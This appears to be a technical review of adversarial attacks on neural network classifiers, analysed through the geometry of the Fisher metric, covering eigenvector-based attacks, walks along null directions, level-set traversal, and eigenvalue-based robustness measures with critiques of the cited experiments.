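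The largest eigenvalue stays large because gradients at different inputs have a common part. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, two inputs at right angles each activate half the units, and a quarter of the units are active for both, so the two gradients have a cosine of about 1/2. When the metric is averaged over many such inputs, its largest eigenvalue is half the sum of all its eigenvalues, which is 1,536 times the mean if there are 3,072 input dimensions. The corresponding eigenvector is the average gradient, so a single perturbation direction affects the output at many inputs. A tiny mean eigenvalue therefore does not protect the classifier against an attacker who can choose the direction.

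Karakida and colleagues mention that the top eigenvector may be related to adversarial attacks, but add that "such a conclusion will require careful considerations". Caution is warranted partly because their setting has random weights and Gaussian noise inputs. The noise varies in every direction, so there are no data-flat directions for training to neglect. Training also causes saturation, this time in weight space. When they trained a two-class network, the largest eigenvalue of the parameter Fisher matrix fell towards zero for the softmax outputs but stayed constant for the raw outputs.

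*Adversarial Attacks as Near-Zero Eigenvalues in the Empirical Kernel of Neural Networks* (2024) proves that adversarial examples are inputs that produce near-zero eigenvalues in the network's kernel, for networks that fit their training data exactly and under mild assumptions on the architecture. The kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs as the trained network represents them. Its eigenvalues are not those of G, so the result does not conflict with the usual association between large eigenvalues of G and vulnerability.

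## Attacks along the largest eigenvectors

A small step changes the output most along the top eigenvector of G, so an attacker would naturally try that direction. Zhao and colleagues built their one-step spectral attack on this idea, and later work added a second step. Both attacks fool networks easily, but their advantage over a plain gradient attack is small or untested, and neither deliberately uses the null directions.

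### The one-step spectral attack

For an ImageNet picture, G has more than 22 billion entries, so Zhao and colleagues never construct it. They find the top eigenvector by power iteration. This method starts from a random unit vector η, multiplies it by G, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of η along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the top eigenvector eventually dominates. The multiplication needs only the gradients of the log-probabilities:

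Gη = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇log pᵢ · η) ∇log pᵢ

On ImageNet this sum has 1,000 terms. Zhao and colleagues approximated it by sampling about 200 classes according to their probabilities, which cut the computing time from about 48 seconds to about 3.

The formula ½δᵀGδ gives the same divergence for v and −v, although one of them may make the classifier more confident in the correct class. Zhao and colleagues chose the sign that raises the loss, then searched along that direction for the shortest step that made the network misclassify the image. They did the same along the gradient of the loss. The table gives the average Euclidean length of these steps, with brightness values between 0 and 1.

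| Benchmark | Network | Along the gradient | Along the top eigenvector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 1.80 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shortened VGG | 1.11 | 1.06 | 5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2% |

The two attacks also had similar fooling rates, the share of images each got the network to misclassify. The rates were 95.0% for the gradient attack and 95.7% for the eigenvector attack on MNIST, 95.2% and 97.9% on CIFAR-10, and 100% for both on ImageNet.

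Both attacks produce perturbations much longer than the shortest possible one. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average length of 0.33 to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any misclassification. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a threefold difference in length suggests that following a straight line lengthens the perturbation much more than choosing the gradient over the eigenvector does.

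### Why the gain is small

For a confident classifier the two directions are nearly the same. Suppose class 1 has probability 1 − q and class 2 has almost all of the remaining q. Let m = z₁ − z₂ be the logit margin. Then

G ≈ q(1 − q) ∇m∇mᵀ

This matrix has rank one and its top eigenvector is ∇m. The gradient of the loss is approximately −q∇m, which lies on the same line. With only two classes, both formulas are exact and the attacks are identical.

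The top eigenvector and the gradient of the loss point in different directions only when several rival classes matter. Suppose the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and the logits are linear with orthogonal, equally long gradients. The top eigenvector is then 15 degrees from ∇m and the gradient of the loss is 19 degrees from it, so the distance to the boundary is only about 2% shorter along the eigenvector than along the gradient of the loss.

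A rival class with a steep margin can make a bigger difference. The gradient of the loss weights each rival by its probability times the steepness of its margin, whereas G weights it by the probability times the steepness squared. For example, a classifier with logits 0, x₁ − 3.9 and 3x₂ − 6 gives class 2 a probability of 2% at the origin and class 3 only 0.2%. The gradient points mostly towards class 2, and a step along it reaches the decision boundary at a distance of 4.2. The top eigenvector points almost exactly towards class 3, and a step along it reaches the boundary at 2.0. A minority of images like this could produce an average gain as large as the one on MNIST.

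The top eigenvector can also point toward a class whose boundary is not the nearest. If the third logit is 3x₂ − 6.9 instead, class 3 becomes a little less likely and the top eigenvector switches to the direction of class 2, where the boundary is 3.9 away. The boundary with class 3 is still closer, at 2.3. So even in a linear classifier, the direction that changes the output fastest may not lead to the nearest misclassified input. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat the top eigenvector as the worst-case perturbation.

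### Eigenvalues and the distance to the boundary

Zhao and colleagues also plotted λ_max against the length of the shortest fooling step for 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The length fell roughly linearly as log λ_max rose. They took this as evidence that the eigenvalue measures how vulnerable the network is at each image.

Saturation would produce the same straight line. For a confident prediction λ_max ≈ e^(−m)‖∇m‖², and if the margin falls at a constant rate, the distance to the boundary is r = m/‖∇m‖. Combining the two gives

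r ≈ (2 ln‖∇m‖ − ln λ_max)/‖∇m‖

If ‖∇m‖ is similar for most images, r falls linearly with ln λ_max. But r would also fall linearly with ln(1 − p), where p is the classifier's confidence, so the plot does not show that λ_max provides any information beyond the confidence score. The plot also does not justify comparing networks by their eigenvalues, because rescaling the logits changes λ_max without moving the boundary.

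### What the "optimality" theorem proves

Zhao and colleagues state a theorem that sufficiently small perturbations along the top eigenvector are "optimal", meaning that the network preserves the length of the geodesic that starts in the perturbation's direction. In the proof, they note that the top eigenvector is not null, so it lies in the transverse space, where the network preserves lengths.

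However, the network preserves lengths in every direction because G is a pullback. The eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue meets the definition as well as the top one does. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the top eigenvector, and it doesn't involve the predicted class.

Its main assumption also fails for softmax classifiers. The theorem requires JₚJₚᵀ to be invertible, where Jₚ is the Jacobian of the output probabilities. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, the rows of Jₚ add up to zero, so JₚJₚᵀ is always singular. Leaving out one class would fix this.

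### Adding a second step

Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) split the budget between two steps in *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*, a later version of their paper on canonical foliations. The first step uses 60% of the budget along the top eigenvector of G at the original input, with the sign that lowers the probability of the predicted class. The attack then recomputes G at the new point and uses the other 40% along the new top eigenvector, with the sign that keeps the angle between the steps below 90 degrees.

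The paper derives the second step from the Riemannian curvature tensor, but the algorithm used in the experiments does not use this formula. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of updating the direction halfway and cannot show that intrinsic curvature matters. This curvature is also the same for every full-rank network. Zhao and colleagues had already tried an iterative version of their attack, which recomputed the eigenvector after every short step.

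Tron and colleagues first tested the two-step attack on a network with eight hidden units, trained on the XOR function. They attacked 5,000 random points in the unit square and defined the fooling rate as the share whose predicted class changed. At the budget where it helped most, the second step raised this rate by about half a percentage point. For points in the central square from 0.4 to 0.6, where the leaves bend most, the gain was almost one point. A straight step near the centre can pass through the region of the other class and end near the opposite corner, which has the original label, and turning halfway can prevent this.

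The XOR network has two classes, so each step follows the gradient of the logit, up to sign. At the starting point, every direction at right angles to the first step is null. If the second step turns by 30 degrees, a quarter of its squared length lies in a direction that was null at the start. The attack exploits this direction by accident, because the first step moves the input to a point where the direction affects the output. The small gain on XOR is evidence that null directions can stop being null within the distance an attacker can move the input.

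Tron and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, and ran similar experiments on CIFAR-10. The table shows fooling rates, which again count changed predictions, at selected Euclidean budgets. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four strong attacks, some of which take 100 steps.

| Benchmark | Budget | One step | Two steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
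| MNIST (ReLU) | 0.5 | 8.8% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| MNIST (ReLU) | 1.5 | 61.4% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| MNIST (ReLU) | 3.0 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 42.8% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 80.9% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 95.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |

Tron and colleagues divide the MNIST budgets into three regimes. With a small budget, a straight step is accurate enough and the second step adds little. With a medium budget, the second step's correction matters most. With a large budget, they argue, the geometry is too nonlinear for the approximation to work. A simpler explanation is that a second step can add little at large budgets, since one step already fools the network on 97% of images at a budget of 3.

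The gain on these benchmarks could come from something other than bending leaves. With three or more classes, the top eigenvector can turn even in a linear classifier, because G depends on the probabilities. In the linear example with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and margin gradients of length 1, the eigenvector starts 15 degrees from ∇m. After 60% of a budget of 4, the angle is only 6 degrees. The turn may also stay within the nine transverse directions of the starting point. Separating these effects would require measuring how much of the second step lies in the starting kernel.

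According to the abstract, the two-step attack is "more efficient at all levels of available budget", but in the table AutoAttack wins by 5 percentage points on MNIST at a budget of 1.5. The main text attributes the loss at medium budgets to AutoAttack's many more steps. The two-step attack does win at the smallest budgets, possibly because its published algorithm, unlike AutoAttack, never forces pixels back into the valid brightness range. On MNIST, where most pixels are completely black, staying in that range rules out many perturbations.

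Counting steps also understates the computation the two-step attack needs. Each step needs the whole Jacobian, which takes about ten gradient computations for ten classes, so a fairer comparison would be with an ordinary gradient attack of about 20 steps. According to the catalogue entry for the code, Ecosyste.ms' *curvnetattack*, the software can run one of AutoAttack's gradient methods on its own, as well as a "very slow" attack along a true geodesic. The paper's tables compare only the one-step attack, the two-step attack and the full AutoAttack, so they don't show whether eigenvectors work better than gradients given the same computing time.

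### Random noise as a test of null directions

Attacks along the top eigenvectors provide little evidence about the kernel, because they start at right angles to it. Random noise is more informative, because on average only 9/784, or 1.1%, of a random direction's squared length lies outside the kernel on MNIST, and only 0.3% on CIFAR-10. If the null directions have no effect over realistic distances, networks should tolerate far more random noise than adversarial noise.

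In the two-class linear case, only the part of a step along the gradient changes the margin. For a random direction, this part is typically about 1/√d of the step's length, where d is the number of input values. A random step must therefore be about √d times the distance to the boundary to reach it, which is 28 times on MNIST, 55 times on CIFAR-10 and 388 times on ImageNet. The same geometry makes it hard to estimate λ_max from random vectors in pixel space, because few of them point anywhere near the top eigenvector. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample from a space with one dimension per class, using a small matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues as G.

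Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d rule holds, up to constants and with high probability, for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries are flat enough. They also showed that an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace needs one of length about r√(d/m), where r is the length of the shortest perturbation in the full space. If m is 1% of d, the required perturbation is only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

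They tested this formula on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 random images for each and subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions. On average, the measured length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. This is the best support so far for the finite-step reading. In a 1% subspace, about 99% of the perturbation's squared length is at right angles to the margin gradient, and nearly all of that lies in null directions. If curvature along random null directions often brought the boundary closer, the measured lengths would be shorter than predicted, but they were slightly longer.

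Random perturbations can have little effect on average even when one direction is dangerous. In the earlier classifier with f(x) = 2 + x₁ − 2x₂², a step of 1 along the null direction x₂ flips the class. If we add 3,070 inputs that have no effect, a random step of length 10 changes x₂ by only about 0.18, and the curved term lowers f by about 0.07. Random noise of that size would almost never flip the class, but an attacker who knew the direction could do so with a step a tenth as long.

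A random subspace also differs from the kernel because it almost always contains part of the gradient. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this with perturbations built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random. These patterns spanned only about one in every 228 input dimensions, yet a faint combination of them changed a network's classification of a photograph. The kernel has far more dimensions, but it excludes the part of the gradient that such an attack uses.

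### Counting orthogonal attacks

Many perturbations at right angles to each other can fool a classifier even if G has rank one. In a linear two-class model, a perturbation of length ε reaches the boundary if its cosine with the direction straight to the boundary is at least r/ε. The squared cosines of perpendicular perturbations with any one direction add up to at most 1. If each is at least (r/ε)², there can be at most

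(ε/r)²

of them. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, proved this bound and gave a construction that reaches it, rounded down and limited by the number of input values.

For example, a classifier with four inputs might have a margin of 2 whose gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1). The gradient has length 2, so the boundary is at a distance of 1. With a budget of 2, lowering any single input by 2 reaches the boundary. There are therefore four perpendicular attacks, although only one direction is not null. Each attack has 75% of its squared length in the kernel, and that part does not change the margin.

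The number of successful perpendicular attacks therefore need not equal the number of non-null directions. If G has rank k, its kernel is the same everywhere, and no perturbation shorter than r succeeds, then at most k(ε/r)² perpendicular attacks of length ε can succeed. This is because each successful attack must have a component orthogonal to the kernel that is at least r long, and the fractions of squared length orthogonal to the kernel sum to at most k over perpendicular directions.

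Tramèr and colleagues used their construction to attack networks trained on MNIST with a budget of 5. They found an average of 44.28 successful perpendicular perturbations on a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. For a convolutional network, the average was 15.18. These counts exceed the maximum rank of 9, but that does not imply that null directions changed the output. In a similar fully connected network, the average distance to the boundary along the attack direction was 1.64. With r set to that distance, the rank-one formula gives 9 perturbations and the rank-nine ceiling is 83. The average count can also exceed the count at the average distance, because images very close to the boundary allow many more perturbations.

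On average, 24.87 of the 44.28 perturbations also fooled a second fully connected network, while only 2.24 of the 15.18 fooled a second convolutional one. Zhao and colleagues also found that, with a budget of 2, eigenvector perturbations computed for LeNet fooled a VGG network on 54% of MNIST images, and those computed for VGG fooled LeNet on 62%. Independent random starting weights could not produce this much agreement, so these attack directions mostly reflect what the networks learned from the data.

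*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the count to budgets that limit the change to each input value. It constructs k perpendicular perturbations that change every value by the same amount, each with a cosine of 1/√k with the sign of the gradient. In a linear model, each has about 1/√k of the effect of the full sign step, so the number of successful attacks again grows as the square of the budget.

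### Attacks at right angles to the gradient

One could test the prediction directly by computing the kernel at an image, running a strong iterative attack, and projecting every step onto that kernel. The fooling rate at each perturbation budget would show how often an attacker can succeed with null directions alone.

One of the less successful methods in Tramèr and colleagues comes close to this. They approximated the loss around an image by a quadratic function, using its gradient g and its Hessian H, and looked for the perturbation r of limited length that maximises

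gᵀr + ½rᵀHr

They then searched for the best perturbation at right angles to the first. The Hessian of the logits is zero inside the linear regions of a ReLU network, so they used a network with a smooth activation, the hyperbolic tangent. The first solution was almost exactly aligned with the gradient, and the best solution at right angles to it did not fool the network.

This result favours the prediction because the kernel makes up nearly all of the space perpendicular to the gradient. It suggests that the strong downward curvature of the two-input example was absent here or too weak to matter. The small entries in H are weaker evidence, because saturation shrinks both the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The test covers only small fully connected networks on MNIST. It also measures curvature only at the original image, so it could miss a null direction that becomes harmful farther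 away.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why distance matters for ReLU networks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for misclassified inputs inside the linear region that contains the image, where the null directions stay exactly null. In the shallower of two fully connected networks, they found one for 93% of test images. In the deeper network, with a budget of 5, they found no input in that region where the runner-up class scored higher than the original one, although the fast gradient sign attack always succeeded. Attacks on the deeper network that made the runner-up win must therefore have left the region, and the null directions can be different outside it.

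## Walks along null directions in trained networks

The most direct test is to move an image along null directions and measure how much the classifier's output changes. Researchers have done this by taking a short step, recomputing the null directions at the new input, and repeating. Such walks can move an image far from its starting point while the output hardly changes. This doesn't show that a single long step would also preserve the output, because the walk follows a leaf, the surface traced out by the null directions, and a straight step can leave that surface where it curves.

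### The projection walk

Grementieri and Fioresi used the following procedure:

1. Choose a random direction u in the input space and keep it for the whole walk.
2. Compute the gradients ∇log pᵢ at the current input.
3. Subtract from u its projection onto the space that these gradients span. The remainder is a null direction.
4. Take a small step along the remainder.
5. Go back to step 2 at the new input.

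Keeping u fixed stops the walk from doubling back, because the remainder never points against u. If each step used a new random null direction, most of the movement would cancel out, and after 1,000 steps the image would typically be only about 32 step lengths from where it started.

The earlier classifier with the logit difference f(x) = 2 + x₁ − 2x₂² shows how a walk differs from one long step. A straight step of length 1 from the origin along the null direction (0, 1) reaches the decision boundary. A walk with u = (0, 1) starts in the same direction, but the null direction at later inputs is (4x₂, 1), so the walk follows the parabola x₁ = 2x₂². At (2, 1), f is still 2, and the walk could continue along the parabola forever without changing the output.

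### How short the steps must be

Even a walk along null directions drifts off a curved leaf, because each step is straight. If the leaves are circles, each step of length h adds exactly h² to the squared radius, by Pythagoras' theorem. For a path of fixed length, halving the step length therefore halves the total increase in squared radius.

Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, used two step sizes to trace a leaf of a small trained network. The network had learned the function exp(x² + y² − 2), whose leaves are circles, and they traced the leaf through (0.25, 0.25). With 1.5 million steps of 0.000002, the output stayed at 0.154072, with errors below one millionth. With 150 steps of 0.05, the path followed the circle only at first. If the network's leaves were exact circles, 150 straight steps of that size, each tangent to the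 circle at its starting point, would double the radius from 0.35 to 0.71.

If v is a null eigenvector, so is −v, and software may switch between them from one step to the next, making the walk retrace its path. Benfenati and Marta prevent this by choosing the sign that agrees with the previous step. Pixels can also leave their valid range. Moving them back is not a null step, so it can change the output. MNIST images are mostly black, so this correction would be needed at almost every step.

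A walk follows the function the network has learned, whether or not that function is correct. When Benfenati and Marta stopped training early, the walk traced an egg-shaped curve instead of a circle, but the output was just as constant along it.

### Walking digits into noise

Grementieri and Fioresi ran the projection walk on a ReLU network with two convolutional layers, starting from MNIST test images. The images became steadily noisier, but the network kept assigning a high probability to the original digit even after the digit was no longer recognisable.

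This result fits the prediction, but random noise might have given nearly the same result. Almost all of a random direction lies in the kernel, so the projection turns it by only about 6 degrees, and the walk is close to a straight line along u. By the √d rule for random noise, a random step would need a length of about 45 to reach a boundary 1.6 away. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel has a length of only 28, and it would make any digit unreadable.

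The projection could still matter, because over a distance of 10 its corrections can add up to about 1, not much less than the distance to the boundary. Testing this would require comparing each walk with unprojected noise of the same length, a comparison that Grementieri and Fioresi do not report.

Tron and Fioresi instead compared two walks on MNIST, projecting the same direction at every step onto the kernel in one and onto the transverse space in the other. The probabilities and the label stayed the same in the first walk, but in the second the label changed to match the new picture.

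In the third paper of their series, Benfenati and Marta made a similar pair of walks but chose a new random combination of eigenvectors at every step. After 1,000 null steps, the network still classified a picture of a 0 as a 0 with a probability of 99.78114% and a picture of a 5 as a 5 with a probability of 99.63834%. Another walk started from a picture that the network classified as a 4 with a probability of 99.7%. After 1,000 steps along non-null eigenvectors, the network classified the resulting picture as a 9 with a probability of about 70%.

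The paper does not report how far these walks went. The step parameter was 0.0001, which would limit the whole path to a length of 0.1 if every random combination had length 1. A change that small would not visibly turn a 4 into a 9, so the combinations were probably longer. If the coefficients had the same distribution in both walks, the null steps were about nine times as long as the others, because each combined about 775 eigenvectors instead of nine. That would make the contrast between the walks more impressive.

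### The collapse of the trace late in training

Grementieri and Fioresi ran these walks on a partly trained network because the trace of G fell rapidly towards the end of training. They used the network saved at step 10,000, when the smoothed trace was about the same as at the start.

Tron and Fioresi later measured the eigenvalues in a network trained on MNIST to 98% accuracy, using 10,000 inputs from each of several datasets. The median largest eigenvalue was at least 70 times smaller for MNIST images than for random noise, or about 19,000 times smaller if the logarithms they report are to base 10. The difference appeared only with training. They interpret it as a drop in rank near the training data, although saturation would also make every eigenvalue small there without changing the rank.

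A collapsed trace weakens the walking test because the output then barely responds to short steps in any direction, null or not. Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 10, which means a confidence of 99.995%. If a walk drifts until the margin has halved to 5, the confidence is still 99.3%, and someone who watches only the confidence would conclude that the output had hardly changed. A walk that starts at a saturated image also stays saturated while it remains on the leaf, because the probabilities, and therefore B, are constant there.

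Using a partly trained network reduces this problem, but the results then apply to a network that its developers would normally have trained further. The kernel does not depend on the probabilities, so another option is to compute it from the differences between the rows of J and to track the margin instead of the confidence. Both remain usable when the trace is close to zero.

### Paths between digits

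Grementieri and Fioresi also walked along transverse directions to see whether they could get from one digit to another. At each step they took the difference between the target and the current image, kept only its transverse part, and moved 0.1 in that direction. In the examples they show, the path reached the target within 5,000 steps, passing through ambiguous shapes for which the network gave every class a low probability. Some paths led to mirror-image digits that look like the letters E and P.

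They then started from images that a null walk had filled with noise. The noise pattern stopped changing after about 5,000 steps, and after 10,000 steps the path had reached only a noisy version of the target digit. They concluded that all clean digits lie on a single transverse surface, the data leaf, and that the other surfaces differ from it in their amount of noise.

The paths are weaker evidence for a single surface than they seem, because a transverse path can change surfaces at a kink. Take a classifier with the logits x₁ + x₃, x₂ + ReLU(x₃) and 0. Where x₃ is negative, the transverse directions are the linear combinations of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Where x₃ is positive, they are the linear combinations of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which include (1, −1, 0). A path can cross the kink at x₃ = 0, move along (1, −1, 0) and cross back onto a different surface, parallel to the one it left.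 The failure to return from noise also doesn't show that the two images are on different surfaces. The procedure stalls wherever the remaining difference from the target lies in the kernel, which can happen even if both images are on the same surface.

The successful paths count against the finite-step reading. In a linear classifier, a transverse path could change the image only within the same nine dimensions at every step, and the rest of the source digit would remain visible. Turning one digit into another requires the transverse directions to change along the way, so some directions that were null at the source must stop being null. This change may take a long distance, however. A path of 5,000 steps has a length of 500, while no two images with brightness values between 0 and 1 are more than 28 apart.

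For CIFAR-10, Grementieri and Fioresi used a network similar to VGG-11. They found the transverse paths hard to interpret and very similar to simple blends of the two images. A blend follows the straight line from one image to the other, and nine fixed dimensions would normally contain very little of that line. So the transverse directions in this network probably changed quickly enough to cover nearly the whole difference between the images over many steps.

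### Walks in transformers

Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, extended the walks to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer first divides its input into pieces, such as image patches or word fragments, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers walked through the space of embeddings and could restrict the changes to chosen pieces. They demonstrated the method on a transformer that classifies handwritten digits and on two versions of the language model BERT, one that detects hate speech and one that fills in missing words.

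A walk in embedding space may pass through points that don't correspond to any real input. For example, a point between the embeddings of two words matches no text. Replacing it with the nearest word moves it off the leaf, so the output may change.

The step size is a bigger concern. Benfenati and colleagues recommend 1/√λ_max for null walks, where λ_max comes from the Euclidean distance between outputs instead of the Fisher metric. They justify this with a theorem about differential equations, using √λ_max to estimate how fast the network's output can change. But the accuracy of a null walk depends on how fast the null directions turn, which √λ_max does not measure. The rule also gives very large steps at confident predictions. In the linear classifier with logits 10x₁ and 0, the boundary is 1 away from the input x₁ = 1, but the recommended step is about 1,560 if the outputs are probabilities.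 A step that long is harmless in a linear classifier, where null directions never turn, but in a network with curved leaves it could end far from the leaf where it started.

The method is also slow because it finds all the eigenvectors of an n-by-n matrix at every step, and the computation this takes grows as n³. The projection walk avoids this, since it needs only one gradient per class.

### Level set traversal

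Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a walk that is fast enough for ImageNet. It starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves toward a target image of another class, such as a Scottish terrier. Each step takes the difference between the target and the current image, removes the part along the gradient of the loss for "goose", and adds 1% of what remains to the current image. It then applies a correction of at most 0.002 per input value to raise the classifier's confidence in "goose" again. The walk stops after 400 steps, or earlier if that confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value.

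This walk holds only the probability of the source class roughly constant, so the other 999 probabilities can change and the walk follows a larger surface than a leaf. This makes little difference when the confidence in "goose" is 0.99, since the other classes share only 0.01, but it matters more for less confident networks.

For an ordinary ResNet-50, the walk ended at images that look almost exactly like the terrier but the network classified as a goose with very high confidence. The table gives averages over about 1,000 source images with five targets each. DeiT-S is an image transformer, and the adversarially trained networks were trained on images perturbed by up to 4/255 per input value. Distances are between the final image and the target, with brightness values from 0 to 1.

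| Network | Confidence at source | Root-mean-square distance | Largest change to any value | Confidence along straight line | Confidence in triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

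The straight line runs from the source to the final image. The triangles have the source image and two final images as their corners.

In a further test on the ordinary ResNet-50, the root-mean-square distance to the target was 0.141 after 100 steps and 0.008 after 400. An unconstrained walk would shorten the distance by 1% at each step. At that rate, the images would have started about 0.385 apart and ended 0.007 apart. Removing the gradient part at every step therefore barely slowed the walk, which could remove nearly the whole difference between an image of a goose and one of a terrier.

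The correction was necessary, though. When Balasubramanian and colleagues set it to zero, the final images looked different from the targets. Even a tiny correction helped a great deal. Without it, the network's confidence fell during the walk, as one would expect if finite steps drift off a curved surface.

Adversarial training had mixed effects. The final images stayed further from their targets, and those for DeiT-S contained visible traces of the source. This is an improvement, because the terrier image now had to change more to be labelled a goose. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was more confident in the source class across the triangles than the ordinary one, at 0.83 compared with 0.56. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to large changes. Their DeiT-S results don't clearly support this, because confidence in the triangles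 fell from 0.68 to 0.59, roughly in line with the fall at the source.

The results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern as those for ResNet-50. For an ordinary network, the final images were 0.020 from their targets, and the average confidence in the triangles was 0.86, below the source confidence of 0.99. For three adversarially trained networks, the distances were between 0.109 and 0.127, and the confidence in the triangles was higher than at the source.

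### From walks to straight perturbations

Walks show that trained networks have very long paths of nearly constant output, but not that a straight perturbation within an attacker's budget is harmless. The walker recomputes the direction at every step to keep the output constant, and Grementieri and Fioresi chose the first direction at random. An attacker would look for the worst null direction and move straight along it.

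Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the network usually remained confident all along the straight line from the source image to the final image of a walk, even though the walk itself can curve. They also used ordinary targeted attacks to perturb an image until ResNet-50 assigned it the class of a second image. By contrast, for the median of 1,000 such pairs, confidence in that class fell almost to zero on the line between the perturbed image and the second one.

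But an algorithm found these long lines by using gradients from hundreds of inputs to search for an end point that keeps the source label, so they are not a sample of null directions at the source. The network's output is also sensitive to small changes in these lines. On average, the line from the goose to the final image is only about one degree away from the line to the real terrier, but the network classifies the final image as a goose. Extending the line even slightly past the final image makes the confidence in "goose" drop rapidly.

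## Using the metric to measure and train robustness

In published measurements, networks with a smaller λ_max are harder to fool with some attacks but not with others, so λ_max doesn't reliably rank networks by robustness. Some defences based on the metric make attacks harder, but the experiments don't show that smaller eigenvalues of G are the reason.

### λ_max before and after adversarial training

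Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained on adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, both on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks with that attack and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then trims the perturbation to keep it within a limit. They ran PGD for 20 steps with a limit of 8/255 per input value. The fooling rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the network misclassify.

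| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean λ_max | 2.38 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Fooling rate, Carlini–Wagner | 93.6% | 29.6% | 68% |
| Fooling rate, PGD | about 99% | 86.7% | 13% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that λ_max fell by almost the same share as the Carlini–Wagner fooling rate. PGD still succeeded on almost nine images in ten, a result they discount because the network had been trained against a different attack. But they present λ_max as a measure that doesn't depend on any attack, so an attack the network has not been trained against is the fairer test.

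The 8/255 limit also allows a longer step here than usual, because the images were enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Changing every value by 8/255 then gives a Euclidean length of 12.2 instead of 1.74. By the quadratic formula, a step of that length could turn a near-certain prediction into a tie wherever λ_max exceeds about 0.009. The mean λ_max fell substantially, from 2.38 to 0.82, but is still far above that threshold.

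### Ranking architectures

Zhang and colleagues also compared four architectures on CIFAR-10, apparently all after the same adversarial training.

| Network | Mean λ_max | Mean of 1/λ_max | Fooling rate, Carlini–Wagner | Fooling rate, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

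VGG16 has by far the smallest λ_max and is the hardest to fool, as expected if a smaller λ_max makes a model safer, but PGD still fools it on more than half of the images. ViT-B/16, an image transformer, has a smaller λ_max than ResNet-18, yet both attacks fool it more often.

The differences between ViT and ResNet-18 may be due to chance. The paper gives a sample size of 500, but the fooling rates match fractions with much smaller denominators: 13/33 and 32/33 for ViT, and 17/74 and 66/74 for ResNet-18. This suggests that the attacks used about 100 images per network, of which ViT had classified only a third correctly. With samples that small, each difference is only about 1.7 standard errors.

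The choice of average also affects the ranking. Averaging 1/λ_max instead of λ_max puts ViT below ResNet-18 in robustness, which matches the Carlini–Wagner ranking exactly. But a few very confident predictions can dominate this average. A single image with a λ_max of 2 × 10⁻⁸ in a sample of 500 would contribute 100,000 to it, more than VGG16's entire score. In another of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, VGG16 has the lowest score of the four architectures, at 1.04.

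λ_max does rank the four networks in the same order as two older measures, the local Lipschitz constant and a score called CLEVER. That agreement is weak support, because all three depend on how steep the network is at or near the input. In this paper, the "Lipschitz constant" is just the size of the gradient at the input itself.

Comparisons across datasets are less consistent. For ResNet-18, the mean λ_max was 5.95 on chest X-rays and 1.11 on ImageNet, but the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the network on 37% of the X-rays and 95% of the ImageNet pictures.

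### The theoretical ranking

Zhang and colleagues also rank the networks' robustness from their architectures alone. The Jacobian's norm is at most the product of the layers' norms, and a small Jacobian implies a small λ_max. The resulting order, from least to most robust, is DenseNet-121, VGG16, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. They call this "largely consistent" with the measurements. DenseNet-121 does have the largest measured λ_max, but VGG16, ranked second least robust, has the smallest and is fooled least often. PGD fools ViT-B/16 most often, although it is ranked most robust.

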